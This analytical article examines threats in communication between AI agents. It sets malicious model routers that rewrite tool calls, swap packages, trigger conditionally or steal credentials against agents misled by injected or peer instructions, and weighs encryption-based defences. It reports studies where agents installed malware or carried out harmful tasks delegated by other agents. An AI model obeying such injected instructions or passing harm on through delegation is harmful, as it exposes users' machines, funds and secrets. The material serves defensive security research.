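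Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* replies that this is mostly an old problem of whom to trust, because Bob could always have taken screenshots and stored them anywhere. Encryption indeed can't fix an untrustworthy recipient, but a person has to decide to take each screenshot, while an assistant can read every conversation on every phone where it is enabled. Copies held by a technology company also create a new target. According to TechSpot, Signal's Udbhav Tiwari warns that governments could ask technology companies for the data their agents have collected instead of breaking encryption or hacking a phone.

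The messaging cases are good evidence that encryption can remain intact while messages reach a reader the sender never considered, but weaker evidence that every agent which reads a message is a legitimate endpoint, because the complaint is that these assistants are not legitimate. In an agent pipeline, someone acting for the buyer usually chooses the translator deliberately. But if the supplier passes the order to another agent without telling the buyer, the buyer is in the same position as Alice.

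### Distrusting messages and limiting agents

People who regard agents that rewrite messages as endpoints recommend putting less effort into securing the channel and more into having agents treat each other's messages as untrusted input and giving each agent only the powers its task requires. *ATA Protocol*, an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026, starts from the similar observation that protocols such as TLS and MLS verify that data reached the correct endpoint but not what authority lies behind it.

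OWASP, a security organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers both protections in its December 2025 list of ten risks for AI agents. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, illustrates "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) with forged messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. A separate entry, ASI03, deals with agents that use leaked credentials to act far outside their intended role.

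The phrase "untrusted input" comes from the security firm Zealynx's interpretation of the category. Its *OWASP ASI07 Explained* describes the failure as treating a message from another agent as a trusted channel instead of as input crossing a trust boundary. One common form is instruction relay, in which an agent forwards text that an attacker controls. For example, the supplier's catalogue might contain a hidden sentence telling buyers to pay a deposit to a new account, and the translator might faithfully include it in a reply to the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent may still send the money, even though the translator's signature is valid and the encryption worked on every link. Another form is authority confusion, in which the receiving agent treats the sender as having more authority than it does. The buyer's agent would make this mistake if it let the translator, which may speak for the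 supplier about the price of chairs, change the buyer's bank instructions.

An agent can't ignore all instructions from other agents, since a subagent that refused every task from its orchestrator would be useless. Distrust has to mean that a request gains no authority just by appearing in a message. The buyer's agent can read the sentence about the deposit, but before it pays, it has to check the account against details it already has or ask a person.

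Limits on what each agent can do matter most when such checks fail. Descope, an identity company, quotes OWASP's advice to issue short-lived, narrow tokens for each task and to tie permissions to each agent's own identity. OWASP also advises human approval for any action that changes an agent's goal. For the chair order, the payment token could allow one charge of up to £6,000 to one supplier and expire that evening. If the translator raised the price to £16,000, the payment tool would refuse the charge.

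OWASP recommends encryption in addition to these measures. For communication between agents, Descope quotes it as advising "end-to-end encryption with per-agent credentials and mutual authentication". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* describes the category as covering attacks on transport and routing as well as on the meaning of messages. Treating every message with suspicion doesn't stop a broker from reading the delivery address.

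The limits also have to reach the agents that enforce them. If the buyer sends the £6,000 cap unsigned through the translator, the translator can raise the cap along with the price. The buyer has to sign the cap or send it directly to the payment tool, and both methods are forms of end-to-end protection. Even then, the cap limits only the amount. The translator could leave out the request for stackable chairs, and the payment tool would correctly approve £5,900 for 40 chairs that don't stack.

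## Whether the greater danger lies in relays or in the agents at the ends

In the chair order, the hidden sentence in the supplier's catalogue could send a deposit to the wrong account even though the translator's signature was valid. A model router could also misdirect the deposit by changing the account number in an honest reply, but a signature would expose that change.

Encryption and signatures are most useful if relays misbehave often, and least useful if harm mostly arrives in authentic messages from agents that someone has misled. People who worry about relays can cite a survey of routers for sale, while those who worry about the agents can cite laboratory experiments in which agents carry out harmful requests from one another.

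### A survey of 428 routers

Most of the field evidence on relays comes from a survey Liu and colleagues published in April 2026. They bought access to 28 model routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who summarises the full paper, they opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it inside a sealed test environment. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also placed Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a small Ethereum wallet in the traffic as bait.

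| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Used the planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show whether they are safer than free ones, although their results were better. If paid routers used stolen credentials as often as free ones did, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of finding none that did so in a sample of 28. Finding one injecting router among the 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 18 per cent.

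One of the two routers that hid their behaviour left the first 50 requests alone, so a customer would have noticed nothing in a brief trial. The other attacked only sessions where the agent ran commands without asking its user in projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

### What a hostile router can do

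Liu and colleagues describe four kinds of attack. In payload injection, the router rewrites tool calls, which is the attack sign-c is meant to detect. Dependency-targeted injection does this to software installation commands, replacing a package's name with a similar one that the attacker has already registered. The command still downloads from the usual registry, so a filter that checks only web addresses lets it through. In conditional delivery, the router attacks only after a trigger appears, such as the fifty-first request. In secret exfiltration, the router leaves messages unchanged and copies the passwords and keys they contain.

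The researchers also built their own router and used it to send altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether the calls matched what the model had written, and at least 99.6 per cent of the altered calls arrived in a usable form. This doesn't show that the agents would have run them, since a permission prompt or a sandbox might have stopped them.

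Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested that step with 400 hand-written injections against Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest version replaced the model's response with a bare malicious command. The most refined version used the same model to regenerate the response so that its explanation matched the command. Without extra protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of zero at every level of refinement. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model helped, but neither stopped the attack completely. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Alignment Isn't Enough*, found that none of four defences fully prevented tampering with responses.

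Liu and colleagues tried three protections that customers can install themselves. One, a policy gate, blocks any command that downloads from an unlisted site or installs an unlisted package. It stopped every ordinary injection and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for instance by hosting the malicious file on a permitted site.

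Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. It caught 89 per cent of plain injections but only about half of the package substitutions and conditional attacks, with false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent, it caught 43.5 per cent of plain injections and almost no substitutions. The last protection, a log that nobody can edit afterwards, lets a customer work out which sessions a bad router handled but doesn't prevent attacks. The researchers generated the commands behind all of these figures themselves, so real attackers may do better or worse.

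### Leaked keys and decoy relays

An honest router operator can still send customers' traffic through someone dishonest. Crosley gives the paper's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large commercial router, to reach the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read all the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

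To see what happens further along such chains, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or an unrelated person was using the key, so the test shows how much one shared key can expose but doesn't show how routers behave.

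The researchers also set up poorly secured decoy relays on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. These received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and outsiders then began routing real work through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions the agent was running commands without asking its user, so whoever controlled the relay could have run commands on the user's machine. The decoys were built to attract careless operators, so the 440 sessions aren't representative of Codex use in general. But the people in those sessions had no way to know their work was passing through a stranger's relay.

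### From resale markets to mainstream gateways

The survey covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, the free ones ran mainly on two open-source templates, and the researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services. They also counted routers rather than traffic. About 2 per cent of the routers injected code, but that figure does not measure how often large commercial gateways do so or what share of the world's agent messages are altered.

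A mainstream gateway handles messages in plaintext, as a reseller on Taobao does, and agents accept its changes to them just as readily. But the gateway's operator has contracts and a reputation to lose, so an intruder is a more plausible danger than the operator.

In March 2026, someone published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, the leading open-source router, on the public registry for Python software. Users have downloaded LiteLLM's ready-made container more than 240 million times. Fu and colleagues report that the malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Neither source reports that the attackers used this access to rewrite tool calls.

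Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because its name matches one the software expects. Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token, obtained through an earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy. Crosley's explanation fits better, since the malicious releases appeared under LiteLLM's own name and version numbers. It is also more worrying, because a customer who installed the official package would still have received malicious code.

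A company that runs its own gateway avoids resellers but is still exposed to software faults. In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that let any authenticated user make the gateway send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. An employee, or a single compromised agent with a login, could have taken the keys that every other agent depended on. The advisory describes the flaw and its fix, so it isn't evidence that anyone stole keys.

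### Tampering with messages between agents

All of this concerns traffic between an agent and its model. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), by contrast, tested an attacker positioned between two agents in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. In their "agent-in-the-middle" attack, the attacker can intercept only messages sent to one victim agent, and knows the task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. A hostile language model reads each intercepted message, evaluates how well its previous attempt worked, and writes a new instruction for the victim. The victim then spreads the damage through its own messages.

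The researchers gave teams of agents multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks, using two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. One aim was to make the team refuse to work. Another was to make it produce something specific, such as an answer shifted by four letters, or a program with an extra function that scans the user's files. They arranged the agents in a chain, in a tree, in a group where everyone talks to everyone, and with random connections. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded at these rates:

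| Arrangement | Shifted answers in biology | Added the scanning function (HumanEval tasks) | Refused biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Everyone connected | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

In a chain, no downstream agent has seen the original message, so none can object. In a group discussion, the other agents often noticed a wrong answer, but they rarely objected to an extra function that left the program working. The attack also succeeded more often when it reached an agent that spoke late. In the fully connected group, moving the attack from the second speaker to the third raised the success rate for shifted biology answers from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent.

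He and colleagues then attacked two systems that use a team of agents to write software. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time through the agents playing chief technology officer and programmer, but never through those playing chief executive and chief product officer. The researchers attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix a goal and an expected output for each phase. These limits on what a message could contain protected some of ChatDev's agents without cryptography.

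This experiment, often cited as evidence about channels, is also evidence about agents. The attacker had the same access in every test, yet with AutoGen's tree, more persuasive wording raised the success rate for shifted answers from 19.5 to 40.7 per cent. A signature check would have stopped the false instruction from reaching the victim, but it would not have helped the agents further along, because the victim did write the messages they received. The agents all used GPT models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

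### Agents that obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models to install malware on a test machine, delivering the instruction in three ways. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and from the openly available Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

| How the instruction reached the agent that could run commands | Models that ran the malware at least once |
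|---|---|
| In the user's own prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent, which had read the document | 18 of 18 |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and drop the caution they show towards people. Their figures support a weaker claim. Each model faced up to 18 attempts by each route (user, document or peer agent) and counted as vulnerable if one succeeded. Only Llama 4 refused the user every time but obeyed a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted prompts hidden in a document but obeyed the user. The results for individual prompts are better evidence of a difference. The most effective prompt hidden in a document worked on 78 per cent of the models, while the most effective one passed on by a peer worked on all of them.

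The agents' roles differed too. The only job of the agent that received the peer's request was to carry out what the other agent sent, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than because the request came from a machine. What the agent could do also mattered at least as much as the source of the request. When the researchers replaced full command access with a tool that could only run a network test, the ranking reversed. Attacks through the user's prompt and the document still worked on all three models they tried, but the peer's request worked on none, because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed. The attack worked again with a different limited tool that had an option for running other programs.

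*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a malicious user instead of a hidden instruction. Each model received 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then as a pair of agents running the same model. In the pair, the first agent received the task and could delegate it to the second, which saw only what the first passed on.

| Model | Tasks done in full alone (of 49) | Tasks done in full by the second agent (of 49) |
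|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

The increases for DeepSeek and Qwen are large, but delegation wasn't the only change. The delegating agents were also given instructions that pressured them to finish, and the single agents were not. The second column counts tasks in which the second agent fully carried out whatever it was asked to do, and GPT-5 passed on a request with its harmful purpose intact in only one of 49 tasks. Some of GPT-5's 18 completed tasks may therefore have been fairly harmless by the time the second agent saw them. Ying and colleagues think instead that GPT-5's rewriting often failed to remove the harm. In a further test where the second agent had tools, GPT-5 made malicious tool calls in 17 of the 49 tasks, which partly supports their view,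 while Claude made none.

No single remedy worked for every model. When Ying and colleagues added a measure to trace accountability, the share of tasks in which DeepSeek delegated harmful requests fell from 65.3 to 6.1 per cent, but the share that GPT-5 carried out in full rose from 36.7 to 53.1 per cent.

Several other studies found the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes a test in which a coding agent refused to write malicious code and the file-reading agent wrote some instead. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when the other agent had higher status, although some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents obeyed most requests from people who didn't own them,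 and that one such request produced 124 email records.

There is also evidence that agents can be more careful. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), teams of three agents shared a code repository and a message board while working on a task with a test that no honest fix could pass. The agents typically checked one another's claims before acting on them, which they could do because the evidence was in the repository. The buyer's agent, however, can't easily check a translator's account of what the supplier said.

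### What a label on a message changes

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) isolates the danger of authentic messages most clearly. The attacker is an authenticated peer that sends tasks over A2A, so its messages would pass both TLS and signature checks. Han sent 900 such tasks to three agent programs running five Chinese models. Each task was designed to make the agent install a program that would later steal files.

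The attack succeeded fully in 27 per cent of cases. The model refused in half of cases, and started but then stopped by itself in 14 per cent. In the other 9 per cent it complied, but the agent's software blocked the action. The success rate varied widely by agent program, from 12 per cent against one called hermes to 24 per cent against OpenClaw and 45 per cent against Claude Code.

Much of this difference seems to come from a short warning that Hermes adds to each A2A message, stating that the sender is untrusted. OpenClaw labels the message only as having come over A2A. Claude Code doesn't support A2A itself, and it added no label in the test set-up. In a test of one attack on one model, Han replaced Hermes's warning with a neutral description, and the success rate rose from zero to 60 per cent over 20 runs. A similar warning on the output of a malicious tool cut the success rate from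 95 per cent to zero.

Han chose the combination of attack and model in which the three programs had differed most, so the label will usually matter less than it did here. An attacker who knows the wording might also find a way around it. Still, with the same channel and model, a sentence telling the model how far to trust the sender accounted for most of the difference.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

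It is tempting to set the 2 per cent of routers that injected code beside the 27 per cent of attacks that succeeded in Han's test, and conclude that agents are the greater danger. But the two figures measure different things. The number of harmful actions to expect from a given route is roughly

H = n × a × s

where n is the number of messages that take the route, a is the share of them that someone attacks, and s is the share of those attacks that succeed.

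Liu and colleagues counted the malicious routers in one market. This count doesn't give *a*, because nobody knows how many messages those routers carry. Fu and colleagues measured *s* for tampered responses and found it close to 1. Han measured *s* for requests from a hostile peer, using attacks designed to produce mixed outcomes rather than to succeed as often as possible. The table in *The Dark Side of LLMs* counts the models with *s* above zero. None of these studies measures how often an agent in ordinary use receives a harmful instruction from a peer.

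The missing numbers can change which danger is greater. Suppose a company's agents exchange a million messages. If a relay alters one in 100,000 and the agents always obey, the relay causes 10 harmful actions. If one in 10,000 carries a harmful instruction from a misled peer and 27 per cent of those succeed, misled peers cause 27. If the two rates are swapped, relays cause 100 harmful actions and misled peers cause about three. The formula also leaves out the theft of secrets, which a relay can copy without any agent making a mistake.

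There is still little research on attacks between agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares its title with the study of non-owners' requests, selected 98 sources on attacks against agents. Only four came from its search for attacks that spread between agents. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of the 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in those sources.

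The relay is the more pressing danger for a developer who buys cheap access from a reseller and lets the agent run commands unattended, but the agents probably are for a company that connects directly to a provider and lets its agents read outside documents. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to mislead it, while altering a message requires control of a machine on its path. A compromised gateway is rarer, but it can affect every agent that uses it at once, as the LiteLLM releases could have done.

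### The incident data that would settle it

To tell whether a relay or an agent caused an incident, an investigator needs the harmful message both as written and as received. If the two versions differ, something on the path changed the message. If they match, the author was hostile, mistaken or misled. Customers investigating a bad tool call now usually have only the received version. Model providers could keep a hash of every tool call and let customers check a random sample against it. These checks would measure how often anyone alters responses, even before providers start signing them.

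Hashes can't reveal theft, but Liu and colleagues' planted credentials would, including on mainstream gateways, as long as researchers recorded how much traffic each gateway carried. To measure the danger from misled agents, operators would have to report the harmful instructions their agents refused as well as those they obeyed. Han could tell refusals from blocked actions because a LiteLLM gateway recorded everything that passed between the agent and its model, so this measurement meant giving a relay the full plaintext.

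Even good incident reports would probably undercount incidents caused by relays. An agent that obeys a harmful request often leaves the request in a log, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face left their messages on a board. But if a relay steals a password, the theft may not be discovered until months later, when nobody can tell which of several relays was responsible.

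## Which relay tasks need the plaintext

A relay can't steal a password that it holds only in encrypted form. How much a sender can encrypt depends on what the relay has to do, and most tasks require far less of the message than relays now receive. The table ranks eight common tasks by the minimum a relay must read.

| Task | Least the relay must read | What fails if the rest is hidden |
|---|---|---|
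| Delivery | The next address | Nothing |
| Choosing a provider | The model's name and any limits on price or region | Choosing by the difficulty of the question |
| Billing | The customer, the model and the number of tokens | Checking the provider's count |
| Caching | Whether two requests are identical | Reusing an answer for a similar question |
| Format conversion | Field names and structure | Changes that depend on the contents, such as trimming a long text |
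| Content filtering | Matches with a list of fixed phrases | Recognising a harmful request in unfamiliar words |
| Summarising or translating | All the text to be rewritten | The task itself |
| Splitting a task | The goal, the constraints and a list of attachments | Any division that depends on a hidden part |

If a sender encrypts a request to one provider's key, no other provider can read it, so the router can't redirect it when that provider is down. The sender can get around this by approving several providers in advance and encrypting the message key separately for each. The router can also route by difficulty without reading the request if the sender's software attaches a label such as "easy". A wrong label mostly hurts the sender, who gets a weak answer or pays too much for a strong one.

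For billing, the router has to accept the provider's token count, although it can roughly check the count against the length of the ciphertext. The customer has the plaintext and can count more precisely, except for any reasoning that the provider charges for but doesn't show.

A cache can work on sealed requests if the sender attaches a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only holders of a secret key can compute. When the same fingerprint arrives again, the relay returns the encrypted answer it stored the first time. This works only among senders who share keys, such as one company's agents, and it reveals to the relay when they repeat a question. If the hash had no key, the relay could compute the fingerprints of likely questions and look for a match. Model providers run another kind of cache, which keeps the work done on one prompt so that a later prompt with the same opening is processed faster.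 The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists attacks that exploit this difference in speed. Another customer could use such an attack to test a guess about how someone's prompt begins, even if no relay could read the prompt.

Format conversion mostly means renaming and moving fields, which a relay can do while the text inside them stays encrypted. But the sender's own software could do the same conversion before encrypting anything, so this task hardly needs a relay.

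### Whether agents can deliver what they can't read

A relay needs only an address to deliver a message, but one that is a language model can still make delivery errors. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) measured how often this happens in *CypherMAS*, a benchmark published in November. Each agent holds a short coded message and a table for decoding some other agent's message. It knows which agent has the table for its own message and can see a map of the network, but it may write only to its neighbours. The message must pass from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the right agent, which decodes it and sends the text back the same way. All the agents do this at once, so each one also relays messages for the others.

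The benchmark covers 11 open-weight models with 4 billion to 753 billion parameters. The table shows results for seven of them, as the share of agents that recovered their message in networks of 25 agents using a fixed message format.

| Model | Star (2 hops each way) | Ring (12 hops) | Chain (about 12 hops on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 69% | 87% |
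| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Small error rates compound over a long path. In the chain, a message and its reply together go through about 25 handovers. If each handover succeeded 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 36 per cent of round trips would succeed, which is the rate for Qwen3.6-27B. Even with GLM-5.2, all 25 agents recovered their messages in only one of three chain runs.

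The models failed in different ways. On the chain, 83 per cent of the messages from Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, were repeats. The gpt-oss models couldn't send several messages in one turn, so they handled one request and dropped the others. Letting agents write in ordinary prose raised the average success rate for seven models and lowered it for four. On the chain, Qwen3.8-27B improved the most, with its success rate rising from 55 to 96 per cent.

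Most models copied the coded text accurately, but Qwen3.5-4B corrupted 27 messages on the chain. The benchmark probably understates this problem, because its codes are short letter substitutions in which a copying error spoils only part of the text. In a properly encrypted message, one wrong character makes the whole message impossible to decrypt. The benchmark also doesn't test secrecy, since the decoded text travels back through the relays in readable form. It includes no proprietary models.

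It makes sense to keep ciphertext away from the model. Ordinary software can store the encrypted data and give the model a short label for it, such as "attachment 2". The model can still send attachment 2 to the wrong agent, but it can't garble the contents, and the wrong agent can't read them. AgentCrypt's wrapper, which encrypts an agent's outputs without involving the model, follows much the same principle.

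### Separate rights for each part of a message

Network engineers have already tried giving relays access to parts of a message. Companies and network operators run "middleboxes", machines that inspect, compress or filter traffic in transit, but these can't read TLS traffic unless they terminate the connection. *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)*, by Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, proposed dividing a connection into "contexts", each with its own keys. The two endpoints decide which middleboxes may read each context and which may also write to it. According to *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020), each endpoint normally gives a middlebox half of the key material for a context, so the middlebox gets access only if both endpoints agree.

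Reading and writing are hard to separate because anyone who can decrypt a record with an ordinary shared key can also encrypt a different one. mcTLS solves this by putting three authentication codes on each record, each made with a different key. Readers hold the first key, writers hold the first two, and only the endpoints hold all three. Suppose the orchestrator is allowed only to read the £6,000 cap but changes it to £16,000. It can compute a new readers' code but not a new writers' code, so the supplier's agent rejects the record. If the translating agent changes the free text, which it is allowed to do, the readers' and writers' codes are valid but the endpoints' code isn't. The supplier's agent can therefore tell that a permitted relay changed the text, but not whether the change was a good one.

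The extra computing time is modest. *Madtls* (2023) applies the same idea to industrial equipment, with read and write rights for parts of a message as short as one byte. On a small low-power board, each 20-byte section took 2.42 milliseconds to process if a relay could read it and 4.22 milliseconds if a relay could write to it, because write access needs two authentication codes instead of one. A message with five writable sections would take about 21 milliseconds. An ordinary server would be much faster, and even 21 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a language model takes to answer.

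Few people adopted mcTLS, mainly because both endpoints had to run a modified version of TLS 1.2. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (2021) calls this its main problem, since all existing TLS software would need replacing. Researchers also found attacks on mcTLS, so ETSI, a European standards body, changed the authentication codes in the middlebox protocol it based on mcTLS. Naylor et al. (2017) later designed mbTLS, which works with endpoints that run ordinary TLS, and argued that no protocol for several parties can have every desirable property.

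Two companies that connect their agents usually control the software at both ends, so they can encrypt individual fields inside the message without changing TLS. Browser developers have less freedom because a browser has to talk to millions of servers that someone else maintains.

OSCORE (Object Security for Constrained RESTful Environments) takes this approach for sensors and other small devices. These devices use CoAP, a compact protocol similar to HTTP, and often reach the internet through a proxy. OSCORE encrypts the body of a request, the path of the resource and the real method (whether the request reads or changes something). The proxy can still read the host and port, which it needs for forwarding. To hide the real method, OSCORE makes most requests look from the outside like a POST, the method for submitting data.

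OSCORE adds few bytes to a message. In one of the standard's worked examples, a request grows from 22 bytes to 35. A bigger drawback is that ordinary proxies can no longer cache answers, because they can't identify which requests are repeated readings. OSCORE has been more successful than mcTLS. The IETF published it as RFC 8613, a Proposed Standard, in 2019, and LwM2M, a widely used system for managing devices, supports it. Its design suits agents because a model router needs to read little more than a proxy does. The sender could leave the model's name and the price limit readable and encrypt the rest.

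### Searching text without decrypting it

A filter has to examine the content, but Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) showed in *BlindBox* that a middlebox can look for known phrases in traffic it can't decrypt. The sender transmits the message twice, once over TLS and once as a series of short pieces, each encrypted separately. The middlebox compares these pieces with its own list of phrases, encrypted in a matching way. A match reveals that the phrase occurs but nothing about the surrounding text. In one version, the middlebox can also decrypt the traffic, but only after a match.

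Most of the overhead comes before the first message. The middlebox needs its search phrases encrypted under the session key, but it mustn't learn the key, and the endpoints mustn't learn the phrases. As *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) explains, both endpoints therefore send a disguised encryption function for every keyword in every rule, and the middlebox checks that the two versions agree. With thousands of rules, setting up a connection takes about a minute and a half. The encrypted pieces also take up bandwidth, and *Towards Practical Encrypted Network Traffic Pattern Matching for Secure Middleboxes* (2020) puts the extra traffic in such designs at up to 77 to 120 times the original.

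BlindBox remained a research system. The bandwidth wouldn't matter much for the chair order, which might grow from one kilobyte to about 100, and two agents that trade every day could spread the set-up time over many messages. The main difficulty is that fixed phrases are a poor way to filter language. A relay could find a known password or a customer's account number, but not the hidden instruction to pay a deposit, because an attacker can phrase that in too many ways to list. Later designs can match more flexible patterns, but they still can't detect meaning.

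### Running a language model on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption could remove this limit, since it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. If the buyer encrypts the number 40, a relay can multiply the ciphertext by a unit price of £147.50 without decrypting it, and whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the result to get £5,900.

A language model is a very long series of such calculations, so in principle a relay could translate an order it can't read. The buyer would turn the text into numbers and encrypt them under the supplier's public key. The relay would then run the model on the ciphertexts using its own unencrypted weights, and the supplier would decrypt the translation.

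Recent systems mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. It can only add, multiply and shift them, so engineers approximate the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's limited capacity. When that runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext in a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 368 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Generating a single word can take more than a thousand bootstraps.

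*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the latest measurement. Its system took 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU, or 25.3 seconds on eight, to process a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens (roughly 100 words) with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. An unencrypted model does the same work in a fraction of a second. Progress has been quick. In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that their open-source system, Themis, took 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, while an older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same machine. The comparison between TurboFHE and Themis is only rough because the two teams used different approximations and settings.

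All these times cover only reading the prompt, but a translator also has to write its output one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) brought generation below 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, but Kanpak and Unat point out that the tokens came from outside the encrypted computation. In such a system, the holder of the secret key has to stay online, decrypt each result, choose the next token and send it back encrypted.

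Kanpak and Unat built the first system that runs the whole loop on a GPU server without that help. It uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far too weak to translate an order. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each token after that took 544, so a 40-token reply would take a little over seven hours. For Llama-3-8B, they estimate 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone.

Filtering is closer to practical use, because a filter needs only one yes-or-no answer. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran three existing filters for harmful prompts on encrypted text, and the decisions matched those of the unencrypted filters 99.7 per cent of the time. The server sees neither the prompt nor the decision. It computes an encrypted value *g*, close to 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one, and returns

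Z = g × Y + (1 − g) × R + noise

where Y is the model's answer and R is a standard refusal. If *g* is 0, the answer vanishes and the refusal remains. In practice *g* might come out as 0.01, which would leave a faint trace of the forbidden answer, so the server adds noise to hide it.

The filter added no delay in these tests, but only because it ran on a second processor while the model spent much longer writing its encrypted answer. Encryption also didn't improve the filters. Without a filter, 11.0 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. Llama Guard reduced this to 7.1 per cent, and the other two filters made almost no difference. The server also can't detect when it has blocked something. This protects privacy, but a relay that has to warn its operator or suspend an abusive customer would need someone to reveal the decision.

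Homomorphic encryption also protects only against reading. Anyone who holds the encrypted cap can add 10,000 to it without knowing its value, and it will decrypt as £16,000 instead of £6,000. Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, assume that the server may try to learn the data but will carry out the agreed calculation. A relay that breaks this assumption could translate a different order, so the recipient would need separate proof that the relay ran the right program on the right input.

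### What sizes and timing reveal

Even perfect encryption of the content leaves the metadata visible. Language models are unusually exposed because providers often send an answer while the model is still writing it. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length. An observer who sees the reply "The chairs stack" arrive word by word learns that its words have three, six and five letters. *NetEcho* (2025) examines seven common ways of deploying language models and finds that the amount of detail exposed varies between them. When a provider puts several tokens in a packet, the observer learns only their combined length.

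*Whisper Leak* (2025) measured how much an eavesdropper can learn from these patterns without breaking TLS. The researchers recorded the sizes and timing of packets from 28 models and trained classifiers to tell whether a conversation concerned a chosen topic, such as money laundering. The classifiers often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms with missed cases. In a harder test, where only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, the classifiers for many of the models still found 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms. Padding packets with random data, grouping tokens and adding fake packets each weakened the attack without stopping it.

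Agents can defend themselves better than people can, because no one is reading the answer as it is generated. An agent can have the provider send the complete answer in one block, padded to a standard size, so that an eavesdropper learns only its rough length and when it was sent. The agent then can't start work on the first part of the answer early, but this rarely matters for an order of chairs.

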